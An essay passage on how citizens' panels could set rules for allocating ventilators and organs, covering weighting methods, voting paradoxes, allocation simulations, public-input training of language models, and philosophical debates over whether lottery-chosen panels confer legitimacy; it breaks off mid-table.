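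Organisers have seldom put the same question about scarce treatment to several panels and published comparable results. The two Australian surgery juries come closest. Both recommended prioritising patients by commitment, severity of obesity and existing illness, but they ranked the three differently. Only the Brisbane jury accepted age as a criterion, reluctantly and for the first few years. The juries differed from each other about as much as they differed from the survey. They heard different witnesses, were recruited differently and ran for different lengths of time, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement was due to chance.

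### Do juries teach people to think like administrators?

Panels could also give the same answer every time because their organisers steer them all the same way. David Price worried about this in health juries. In *Choices without reasons* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2000), he argued that the juries replace people's everyday moral language with the language of maximising social welfare.

His main example was a 1996 jury in Cambridge, the first in Britain according to its organisers' article, *Setting priorities*. Sixteen jurors spent four days considering how the health service should set priorities. One of their cases was Child B, a girl who had been refused a second bone marrow transplant by the local health authority. Most jurors sympathised with her on the first day. By the last day, they had decided that effectiveness mattered more than taking risks, and that the authority had been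 right.

Price gave several reasons for thinking that persuasion had produced this change. The jury's question, about which criteria should set priorities, assumed that the right answer was the one with the best overall results. It left little room for rights, dignity and kindness, which people normally also raise when they talk about health care. The organisers had reduced a case that reached the Court of Appeal to a choice between "effectiveness" and "risk-taking". Reports of juries seldom recorded why jurors decided as they did, and moral philosophy has no decisive argument for welfare over other values. Price therefore preferred to let people vote out those who set health policy.

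The Dutch panel gives him some support, since its members moved towards costs and cost-effectiveness after learning about budgets. But most of the NICE Citizens Council wanted exceptions for rescuing identifiable people, contrary to the institute's own methods, and the Londoners doubted that hospitals should maximise life-years. People can also accept a limit for good reasons. If the Dutch members had wrongly believed that there was money for everything, correcting that mistake was part of the panel's job.

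Price's objection is weaker for tragic tradeoffs than for budgets. He feared that juries make it acceptable to deny treatment to sick people, but when two patients need the same ventilator, one of them will go without under any rule. How organisers frame the choice still matters, since asking which rule "achieves the most" all but excludes a lottery.

His claim that reason cannot settle questions of value also counts against his remedy, because campaigners persuade voters too, often with less evidence and less time. Elections do have the advantage of letting everyone take part and vote out those responsible.

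Later juries provide some evidence that members do more than absorb what they hear. In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, jurors challenged experts, asked for information they lacked and said they had changed their minds after talking to one another. However, people can ask good questions and still be influenced by the choice of witnesses.

Researchers have also begun to check for the reasons that Price found missing. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (2026) offers a checklist for citizens' juries that covers whether jurors thought the witnesses represented a broad range of perspectives and whether they felt comfortable with the amount of disagreement. Reviewers also search the transcripts for places where jurors justify their views and weigh tradeoffs.

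A checklist cannot measure how much a different question or facilitator would have changed the result. In the driverless-car surveys, a difference of a few words moved answers by more than 16 points. The surgery juries all had the same facilitator, so comparing them cannot show how much the facilitator mattered. To measure either effect, organisers would have to randomly assign similar people to panels that differed only in the facilitator or the wording of the question.

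### Using both methods

The Australian surgery team suggested combining the two methods. A jury would first decide which criteria deserve consideration, and a large representative survey would then estimate how much weight the public gives each. Finally, the jury would meet again to examine the results and make its recommendations.

For ventilator allocation, the jury could remove criteria it found indefensible, such as a patient's social status, before anyone calculated weights for them. The survey would then provide the numbers that the Dutch members struggled to produce, from a sample large enough to reduce chance error. At the second meeting, jurors could see how those numbers would affect patients like Ruth and Owen, and object if they could not defend the result.

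## How could a panel's conclusions become a rule that a machine can follow?

Suppose a panel on ventilators recommends that hospitals "balance efficiency with fairness". A programmer could not use that to choose between Ruth and Owen. Efficiency could mean saving lives, which favours Owen, or adding life-years, which favours Ruth, and fairness is just as ambiguous. Even if the panel defined both terms, "balance" would not specify how much of one to give up for the other.

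Officials write equally vague rules. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* points out that American federal regulations require "sound medical judgment" and the "best use" of donated organs. Those phrases don't settle whether an organ should go first to a patient nearby or to a sicker one farther away. A rule that a machine can follow has to specify which facts count, how to measure them, and what to do when they favour different patients.

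### Four forms a rule can take

A weighted score works like the one used to allocate donated lungs. Suppose the panel wants the score to count a patient's chance of recovery, expected years of life afterwards, and order of arrival, each rated from 0 to 1. A patient expected to live thirty years or more gets a 1 for years, and whoever arrived first gets a 1 for arrival.

| Factor | Weight | Ruth's rating | Owen's rating | Ruth's points | Owen's points |
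|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.315 | 0.504 |
| Years after recovery | 0.26 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Order of arrival | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 0.110 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.529** | **0.556** |

Owen gets the ventilator. But if 15 years were enough for the full rating, the ratings for years would double, and Ruth would win by 0.633 to 0.608. The weights are the same in both versions, so if a panel chose the weights and left the scale to a programmer, the programmer's choice of scale would decide between Ruth and Owen.

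A strict priority order compares patients on the most important factor and considers the next one only if they tie. If recovery ranks first, Owen has priority over Ruth, however many years she could gain. American kidney allocation still works largely this way. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2023) lists the classes of patient for each grade of kidney. The best kidneys are offered first to patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's kidney, then to past living donors near the donor hospital, then to children nearby, and then to people nearby who have lost or are about to lose access to dialysis.

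Under a strict order that puts chance of recovery first, a patient with an 80% chance beats one with 79%, whatever else is true of them. One fix is to treat chances within 10 points of each other as equal and then compare expected years of life, but this can create a cycle in which every patient loses to another. Suppose three patients have chances of 80%, 72% and 64%, and could expect 5, 10 and 15 more years. The 72% patient beats the 80% patient on years, and the 64% patient beats the 72% patient on years, but the 80% patient beats the 64% patient on recovery. Fixed bands, such as 70% to 79%, avoid the cycle, but they put 79% and 80% in different bands, so a one-point difference can again decide the outcome.

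Forbidden factors and thresholds rule out some choices. A panel might ban any use of sex, or refuse a ventilator to anyone with less than a 10% chance of recovery. Ruth and Owen both pass that threshold, so the hospital would still need another rule to choose between them. Bans can also be hard to apply. Doctors estimate a patient's remaining years partly from her age, so a panel that banned age but kept "years after recovery" as a factor would still be using age indirectly.

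Finally, a developer could train a language model to follow written principles, such as "prefer the patient who is more likely to recover, and do not treat a longer remaining life as worth more". These principles would also favour Owen. Unlike a formula, the model could consider a nurse's note that Owen had got much worse since his doctor estimated 80%. But its decisions would be harder to check than a formula's, and an irrelevant phrase in a patient's file might change them.

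A hospital can combine these forms, for example by excluding forbidden factors, then applying a score, then drawing lots between patients who tie.

### Getting weights from comparisons

The Dutch panel found it hard to trade criteria off against one another, and most people would struggle to say whether recovery should count for 55% or 65% of a score. Comparing two factors at a time is easier. The analytic hierarchy process, which OPTN used for its 2022 kidney exercise, turns such comparisons into weights.

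Suppose the panel considers recovery three times as important as years and five times as important as arrival, and years three times as important as arrival. Each entry in the table below is the row factor's importance divided by the column factor's importance.

| | Recovery | Years | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Years | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Arrival | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

*Measuring Quality of Public Hospitals in Croatia Using a Multi-Criteria Approach* gives a way to estimate the weights by hand. Divide each entry by the total of its column, then average across each row. The columns add up to 1.53, 4.33 and 9, so the weight for recovery is

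(1/1.53 + 3/4.33 + 5/9) / 3 ≈ 0.63.

The same steps give 0.26 for years and 0.11 for arrival, the weights in Ruth and Owen's score.

The panel's answers do not fit together perfectly. If recovery is three times as important as years, and years three times as important as arrival, then recovery should be nine times as important as arrival, but the panel chose five. To measure the discrepancy, a computer finds the exact weights w, which satisfy

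Aw = λw,

where A is the table of comparisons and λ is its largest eigenvalue. For n factors, λ equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger if they are not. *Study on Lifestyle Evaluation Systems for the Health of Chinese Elderly* works through a table with the same numbers and finds that λ is 3.0385. The consistency index is

(λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.0385 / 2 ≈ 0.019.

Dividing this by 0.58, the typical index for random answers about three factors, gives a consistency ratio of 0.033. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable.

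Suppose the panel had instead considered arrival three times as important as recovery, and kept its other two answers. Recovery would then outrank years, years would outrank arrival, and arrival would outrank recovery. The method would give each factor a weight of one third, but the ratio would be 1.15, so the organisers would know to ask again.

The check detects inconsistent answers but not bad ones, so a panel that consistently rated social status nine times as important as survival would pass. A panel's averaged answers can also have an acceptable ratio even when its members sharply disagree.

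The Bradley-Terry model needs even less from people, who only have to choose between two patients. It gives each patient i a score p_i and assumes that the probability of a randomly chosen person preferring i to j is

p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A computer then finds the scores that best fit the choices. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with 100 people comparing patients a, b and c. If 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c and 58 choose b over c, the scores are about 1, 0.57 and 0.40. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59, which is close but not exact because three scores cannot match every possible set of answers.

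The scores measure how often people agree, not how much they care. If nearly everyone slightly prefers one patient, her score will be far above the other's, even though nobody thinks the difference between them is large.

### Testing public weights in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to put public preferences into a working algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Often several sets do equally well, and the standard algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily.

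The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which facts about patients a kidney policy should and should not consider. The facts people most often said it should consider were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably led more people to name it.

Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in these three respects. Each participant judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients, which took seven minutes on average.

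| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
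| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against patients more than a history of cancer did. No expert told participants how either would affect a transplant, and they had no chance to discuss blame. Participants in Dolan and colleagues' study, who did hold discussions, dropped similar penalties for drinkers.

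The researchers had not asked survey respondents whether one highly ranked patient should come before two lower-ranked ones, so they used the scores only to break ties. Their program's first run finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. The second run searches for the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B have donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the other pairs but not both. If the two type B patients are 30 and 70 years old and otherwise alike, the new program chooses the 30-year-old.

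In 20 simulations of five years each, the old and new programs both matched about 62% of pairs. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match under the old program, but the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile.

Almost all the change was among pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB. Patients with type O can receive kidneys only from type O donors, and donors with type AB can give only to type AB patients. Other pairs usually found a match whatever their score. A panel might easily approve a rule that "only breaks ties" without realising that losing ties could take away most of a 70-year-old type O patient's chances of a match.

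The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the patients in the same order. The results hardly changed. A panel that wanted a tie-breaker for an exchange could therefore rank the profiles without calculating scores. Ranking alone would not work for a composite score like the one for lungs, where the size of each weight matters.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their aim was to show that the method works, and they would want patients, donors, surgeons and others to help set the weights. They also suggest that whoever judges the profiles should first be able to consult experts, as members of a mini-public can.

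### When majority votes contradict each other

A panel can answer every question clearly and still give a programmer instructions that nobody could follow. Suppose 30 members, in three groups of ten, vote on three statements.

| | Hospitals should rank patients by the best prediction of survival | The best prediction uses age | Age may affect a patient's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
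| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 20 to 10** | **Yes, 20 to 10** | **No, 20 to 10** |

The panel as a whole has told the programmer to use a prediction that depends on age without letting age affect anyone's rank, even though no member has contradicted herself. Group 2 wants to rank patients by survival but thinks measures of organ failure predict it just as well without age. Group 3 accepts the statistics but would rather go by order of arrival.

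The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same problem in courts in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List later proved that no ordinary voting method can avoid it. They required a method to accept any combination of coherent individual views, always produce a complete and coherent set of answers, decide each statement only by the votes on that statement, and respect unanimous votes. For statements connected like these, only a method that lets one person decide everything meets all four conditions.

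Every solution therefore has a drawback. The panel could vote only on the premises, the ranking and the claim about prediction, and derive the conclusion from them. Age would then count, although 20 of the 30 members opposed it. This method also rewards insincere voting. If Group 2 pretended to oppose ranking by survival, the panel would reject that premise and age would not count. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that working out how to cheat in this way can be extremely hard for a computer, but that offers little protection when a panel is considering only three statements.

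Voting only on the conclusion would keep age out but leave the programmer without a rule. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that an incomplete result like this may be enough in law, where a court mainly needs a verdict. But a hospital would still need to know whether to build a survival model without age or stop ranking by survival.

The panel could instead vote on the statements in a fixed order and let earlier votes bind later ones. Whoever chose the order would then have great influence. If members voted on the ranking first and the use of age second, they would have to conclude that the best prediction does not use age, a factual claim that 20 of them think is false. Leaving one statement undecided would also remove the contradiction, but someone else would then have to make the decision.

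A panel's majority decisions cannot contradict each other if its members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. Discussion might bring a panel closer to this pattern, but organisers can't rely on that.

A panel can also resume its discussion if someone checks the votes for contradictions before the members go home. The members could consider a statement that was not on the ballot, such as ranking patients by the best prediction that leaves out age. Group 2 would probably accept that, and Group 1 might accept it as second best. Before they decided, a statistician could tell them roughly how many more patients would die because the predictions were less accurate.

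### Seeing who gains and who loses

Simulations can show a panel the consequences of a proposed rule before the panel settles on any weights. The software applies the rule to records of past patients and donors and estimates who would have received each organ.

American transplant committees used to turn their conclusions into rules by trial and error. They chose weights, waited for the results and tried again. Papalexopoulos and colleagues report that the previous reform of kidney allocation took a decade and well over 30 simulated options. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a new algorithm that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, down from more than six hours.

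For the planned kidney score, the committee began with extreme weights to learn how the factors interact. Giving proximity more weight shortened travel, but hard-to-match patients got fewer transplants because suitable kidneys no longer reached them. Giving waiting time less weight lowered transplant rates for Black candidates and for people on dialysis for more than five years.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then let committee members start by describing the results they wanted. Software searched more than 50,000 simulated policies for the weights that would come closest to producing those results. For example, the committee wanted children and past living donors to keep their high priority, and it required that racial, gender and geographic disparities be no worse than under the existing rules.

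The researchers next tested the effect of loosening some of the limits. They let travel distance rise by 10%, 25% or 50%, and let transplant rates fall by 3% or 5% among the fifth of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Longer travel reduced disparities between groups. When the patients with the best prospects received slightly fewer transplants, people with long waits got kidneys sooner. The committee picked four policies for more detailed testing.

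The simulations also showed that the committee's original scale could have caused patients with blood type B to lose access to kidneys. The committee had wanted to prevent this for types O and B, so it wrote a new scale based on how many candidates were competing for each compatible donor.

Members of a mini-public could use the same tool without knowing the mathematics. Organisers could ask them how many transplants for younger, healthier patients they would give up so that others did not wait as long, rather than whether waiting time should make up 20% or 30% of a score. A panel on age could use a German team's simulation, *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany*, which tested what would happen if the country dropped a special programme for older patients. Younger adults would wait less and transplants would last slightly longer overall, but older people would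 find it harder to get a kidney.

Someone still chooses which results appear on the screen and what counts as acceptable. The kidney committee required disparities to be "no worse" than before, which made existing inequality its baseline, but a panel might have demanded an improvement.

The forecasts are also uncertain. Papalexopoulos and colleagues predicted that the new lung score would prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, a reduction of about 20%. In independent simulations, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients predicted a reduction of 87 deaths, or 40%. A panel deciding how much travel to accept to prevent those deaths would want to see both figures.

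Larkin and White caution that their simulations assume hospitals will keep accepting and refusing organs as before. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that this assumption is a basic weakness, because hospitals, doctors and organ recovery organisations change their behaviour when the rules change. The surge after 2023 in lungs allocated out of sequence fits that argument.

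### Training a language model on public principles

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an early experiment in training a language model on principles from the public. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, built on a method in which a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a written list of principles (its "constitution") and revises it. The model then compares pairs of answers, and training rewards it for producing the kind that better fits the principles.

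About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, voted online on proposed principles and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, and kept principles with support in both main opinion groups. About half of the public's version overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people.

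The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. They also had similar political leanings, but the public's model gave less biased answers in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes.

So public principles can shape a model without making it less capable. The experiment is much weaker evidence that they could govern decisions about who is harmed. Nobody tested the models on anything like the choice between Ruth and Owen. Participants voted without hearing witnesses or discussing the principles, so this was closer to a survey than a mini-public. The organisers also dropped principles that divided people, including opposing statements about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. That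 is sensible for a general chatbot, but a triage panel cannot drop the question of whether age should count just because its members disagree.

Developers have since used public input mainly as advice. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle about disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, consulting outside experts. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the models should behave, and adopted some but not all of the changes they suggested.

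For allocating ventilators, it would probably be safer to use a language model only to find the relevant facts in patients' files, have a doctor confirm them, and then rank the patients with a simple formula. The panel's priorities would then remain visible in the formula.

### The choices left to engineers

Even a formula with agreed weights depends on how its inputs are measured. For decades, American laboratories estimated kidney function with equations that included race and made Black patients' kidneys seem healthier than they were. Patients begin to earn waiting time once their kidney function falls low enough, so many Black patients started later than they should have. The biased test therefore also biased time on the waiting list, a factor that looked neutral. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that a 2023 policy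 restored the lost time and that transplants for these patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, although rates have since begun to fall.

Missing data can matter just as much. The SOFA score in New York's ventilator protocol gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. Suppose four of Ruth's 10 points depend on a blood test that the laboratory has not finished. If the program treats a missing result as normal, her score falls to 6, she moves from yellow to red, and she enters a lottery with Owen. If it assumes the worst result, healthier patients could lose a ventilator because their hospital was slow to test them. A programmer has to choose one of these assumptions or make the program wait for a doctor, and few panels would think to ask which option the program should use.

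The panel can't write a rule for every case. A patient might arrive with her own ventilator from home, and a program that counted every machine in the building could offer it to somebody else. But the panel can decide when the program must stop and call a person, who that person should be, and what happens if nobody answers in time. A language model might handle a case the panel didn't foresee better than a fixed program would, or it might invent a rule that the panel would have rejected.

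Members could check the engineers' work with test cases. Before seeing any output, they would decide several dozen invented cases, including some with missing results and odd circumstances. The engineers would not see the cases until it was time to run them through the program, so they could not adjust it to pass. Each mismatch would be either a programming error or a consequence of the rule that the panel had not foreseen, and members would need to work out which.

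They could also ask the engineers to change one fact at a time, such as making Ruth 40 and leaving the rest of her file the same, to see whether her rank changes. A separate test would run the rule on past records and compare the results by age, sex, race and income. A program can pass the first test and still give older people far fewer ventilators, because older people tend to have worse organ failure. The panel would have to decide whether it had meant to stop the program from using age or to protect older people from being denied ventilators more often.

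The hospital would need to repeat these checks whenever engineers updated the program. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* criticises the older American organ scores for being hard to adjust as medicine changes, but a system that changes easily can also drift from what the panel approved. The hospital could keep the panel's test cases, run them on every new version, and call members back if any answers changed.

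## Would a rule be legitimate because a mini-public chose it?

Suppose a panel has approved a ventilator rule, the engineers have built what it asked for, and the program gives the ventilator to Owen. Ruth's family could reasonably ask what gave a few dozen strangers the right to make that rule. A defender of mini-publics can answer with an argument in four premises:

1. Expertise alone cannot settle a tragic tradeoff.
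2. The people who have to live under a rule have a right to an equal say in making it.
3. A representative and well-informed panel shows what the public would conclude after reflection.
4. The public therefore has reason to accept the panel's rule.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that a good forecast of what people would think gives them a reason to go along with it. Most of the philosophical dispute is about that assumption, but the earlier premises have problems too.

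### Can experts settle the question?

As the lung score showed, experts can predict what a rule would do, but their predictions do not determine how much each effect should count. Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, make the same point about regulation in general. When American officials decide how far to cut air pollution, they must weigh health against economic cost, which always means balancing values.

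Ethicists study values, and one who has thought about triage for 20 years may notice things a panel would miss. That is a good reason to call ethicists as witnesses. But ethicists disagree about age, life-years and lotteries, so whoever appoints one to decide has largely chosen the answer already.

Experts cannot settle the question alone, but that doesn't show that 40 people chosen by lot can. But the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group finds better solutions because it brings more perspectives to a problem. This is part of her case in *Open Democracy* (2020) for giving lottery-chosen assemblies much of the power that parliaments now hold.

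The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, thinks this defence undermines itself. If only the quality of the decision matters, organisers should add foreigners with useful knowledge and remove citizens likely to be biased, as courts do when they select a jury. An exact cross-section of the population is very unlikely to always decide best. The organisers of the Canadian kidney panel faced this choice when they excluded people with kidney disease and those close to them, which probably made the panel more impartial but also made it less representative of Canadians.

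A defender of mini-publics can argue that ordinary people should decide because the rule will govern them, without claiming that panels decide best.

### Does a lottery give people an equal say?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He objects, among other things, that these decisions do not require the kind of legitimacy that participation is supposed to provide, that participation is redundant, and that it uses a lot of resources.

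The objection about legitimacy is persuasive for much of AI, but less so for organ allocation. A company that uses software to recommend films forces nobody to watch them, so it hardly owes the public a vote on the design. An American patient who dislikes OPTN's formula cannot join a rival network, and the formula may determine whether she lives. The case for justifying software to the people subject to it is therefore at least as strong here as for any other use.

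The objection that a mini-public would be redundant is harder to answer, because OPTN already has committees, a board, a federal supervisor and periods for public comment. These channels have worked badly at times. The kidney exercise included only about four people from outside the transplant world, and the board changed the lung weights before asking for comments. But these failures are as much a reason to repair the existing channels as to add a panel. The strength of the objection about resources depends on the question being decided. It would be wasteful to convene an assembly for 19 days over every adjustment to a score, but not over whether age should count, since the answer could stand for a decade.

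In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common objections to democratizing AI are misconceptions. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Even if all eight objections fail, a further argument would be needed to show that a panel chosen by lot is the right form of democracy.

The difficulty is that a lottery gives people an equal chance of having a say, but most people are never selected. In a country of 50 million adults, each adult has a 1 in 500,000 chance of a seat on a panel of 100. Even with ten such panels every year, a person would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of serving at some point in 60 years.

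Landemore answers that elections are unequal in a different way, because although everyone has one vote, people with money, connections and confidence are far more likely to hold office. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, which is a real advantage over a parliament made up largely of lawyers. But a country that chose its president by picking one citizen at random would also give everyone an equal chance, while giving almost nobody a say.

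An equal say may also be unfair when people have unequal amounts to lose. Hofweber and his co-authors give the example of a city deciding where to put several polluting power plants. If everyone's vote counts equally, most residents will vote to put all the plants in one neighbourhood that is not their own. Triage rules can disadvantage people with a rare disability in the same way. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a randomly drawn panel of 40 will include none of its members about two times in three.

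### People with something at stake

In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that AI researchers and companies have reduced democracy to lotteries and discussion. They think this version appeals to engineers because it treats a panel as a compressed copy of the public, and discussion as a way of finding the best answer. It leaves out parties, social movements and associations, in which people with lasting interests compete, bargain and expect to meet again. People accept losing partly because they may win next time, and a panel that meets once cannot offer them that chance.

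Farrell and Han prefer the way an earlier American formula for allocating kidneys came about, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to include patients and donors' families. The debate lasted a decade. Not everyone was happy with the result, but most participants could accept it.

This works for kidneys because patients wait for years and have time to organise. Ruth had no particular interest in triage the day before she caught pneumonia, and no association of future ventilator patients existed to bargain for her. Disability and age advocates did improve Maryland's plan, but they spoke for only some of the people it covered. A lottery at least brings in people who do not yet know that the rule will matter to them. Farrell and Han accept that citizens' juries can play "an important subsidiary role",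 and say they have exaggerated the contrast to make their argument clearer.

### Does a panel show what the public would think?

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed deliberative polling, makes the best-known case that a mini-public's choice would make a rule legitimate. He argues that members of a good random sample start with the same mix of views as the country. They then hear balanced evidence and discuss it, so their later views show what the country would think if everyone could do the same.

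Fishkin's example is a 2011 deliberative poll on pensions in Japan. Ordinary polls had found that close to 70% of the public wanted to replace the state system with individual funds. In the deliberative poll, support started at 69% and fell to 29% after members had considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. Fishkin asks which of these figures a government should follow. The 69% is like the verdict a jury might have given before the trial, which nobody would prefer to the one it gave afterwards.

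The comparison is a good one, although a second panel might not have arrived at the same 29%.

*Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), from the British think tank Policy Exchange, makes a different complaint. It looks at assemblies that were followed by a popular vote and concludes that they predicted the result poorly. There are exceptions, such as the Irish vote on abortion. Fishkin can also reply that he is predicting what people would think after several days of study, which few referendum voters have done. That reply is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test, because his supporters can count agreement with the voters as a success and explain away disagreement. A better test would be to put the same question to several panels and see whether they reach similar conclusions.

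Lafont accepts that Fishkin's sample is representative but rejects the conclusion he draws from it, because even a perfect panel would show only what a majority would think. Suppose a panel votes 60 to 40 to count life-years. Both sides heard the same witnesses, so someone who wasn't on the panel cannot know which side they would have joined. They may even have reason to expect that they would have been in the minority. In Maryland's forums, for example, Black participants were much less willing than white participants to count life-years.

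Learning also moves members' views away from those of the rest of the public, as happened with the Dutch panel. Lafont considers it usurpation for members to speak as "the people" after that. Fishkin agrees that the gap exists, but he sees it as the purpose of a mini-public.

### Do outsiders have to defer blindly?

Lafont's best-known objection is to the step from what a panel thinks to what everyone else should accept. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made herself, with the relevant information and time to think. Blind deference is different from ignorance of the subject. Owen may know nothing about organ failure scores and still sensibly trust a patients' association that shares his values, while a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, however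 much she knows about politics.

People can't choose a panel's members for their views or vote them out, as they can with members of parliament, because the panel is selected by lottery and disbands when its work is done. Lafont argues that people who coerce others owe them a justification that engages with their actual views, even if those views seem plainly wrong. A government that simply enforced the panel's decision would make everyone else obey without giving them that justification.

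Fishkin answers that nobody has to follow the panel blindly if it publishes its reasons. In Japan, for example, anyone could see that members had turned against individual funds because of the risk. Lafont responds that people who read the reasons and find them convincing are trusting their own judgment and no longer need to trust the panel. The panel is still useful, though, because most people would never have come across those reasons without it.

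Another reply, which Lafont attributes to the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, is that deference is not blind if citizens authorise a body to decide and can withdraw that authority. She objects that by this standard a country under a dictator would be a democracy as long as the people could dismiss him later. The comparison is unfair when a panel writes one rule and disbands, especially if parliament can repeal the rule the following year. But Lafont is right that agreeing to be bound does not make the panel any more likely to share a citizen's values.

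The philosopher Robert Goodin points out that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way over many decisions. Lafont accepts that someone who deferred for that reason would not be deferring blindly. The argument helps a person whose views vary from issue to issue, but not people who expect to be outvoted every time. Nor does it help a patient who needs a ventilator once, because the benefit it describes comes only over many decisions.

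In *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, the political scientists Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020) propose a middle position, "semi-blind deference", in which some citizens treat a panel's advice as a trustworthy signal. Lafont would use panels to improve public debate, but Bächtiger and Goldberg doubt that panels can do much to improve it in societies as polarised as today's.

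Lafont would let panels advise on policy and challenge it. If a panel of ordinary people changed its mind after hearing the evidence, a minority could use the result to contest a settled policy. Disability groups, for example, could contest a triage rule this way. She also warns that bypassing the public invites a backlash. Something like this happened during the pandemic, when two hospitals withdrew their ventilator protocols after people had read them.

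Her objection succeeds against a panel whose vote would automatically bind everyone, but it is much weaker against one that drafts a rule for an accountable body to adopt, amend or repeal. Every existing system also requires some deference. American lung patients depend on weights chosen by a board that few of them could name, and they have less reason to think its members share their values than they would with a cross-section of the country. The panel's work is therefore a reason to take its rule seriously, and perhaps to prefer it to a committee's, but the authority to impose the rule has to come from somewhere else.

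### Legislatures, expert bodies and fair procedures

A legislature is the obvious source of that authority. Voters choose its members, can remove them, and can watch them debate. The Canadian triage panels themselves wanted a protocol in law or official policy before the next crisis. But legislators have little to gain from announcing who will go without a ventilator, and they are unlikely to debate whether the weight for distance should be 10% or 15%, so in practice they would delegate the details.

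Public involvement may also do harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose argument Lafont discusses, imagines a country where lenient sentencing works well until an offender who was spared prison commits a terrible crime. A politician can then win votes by demanding harsher sentences, even if they would do no good. Pettit would have a commission that includes ordinary citizens oversee sentencing. A photograph of a child who was refused a ventilator could undo a triage rule in the same way. Lafont answers that only an informed public offers lasting protection. She argues that European politicians cannot easily revive the death penalty because most Europeans have settled their view of it. That may be true of the death penalty, but few people have thought about triage, and a hospital cannot wait for them to settle their views.

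Expert bodies know the consequences of a rule and can correct it quickly. The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) raised the points for patients with type O blood within months of discovering that its score for allocating lungs had harmed them. But such bodies mostly work out of public view, where organised groups have the most influence. Hofweber and his co-authors warn that a decision can look arbitrary if people cannot find out the reasons for it, even when officials had good ones.

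In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a third alternative, called accountability for reasonableness, after studying how American health insurers decide what to cover. They argued that because reasonable people disagree about principles, the losers need to be able to see that the process was fair, and they set four conditions for such a process.

| Condition | What it requires | What a mini-public provides by itself |
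|---|---|---|
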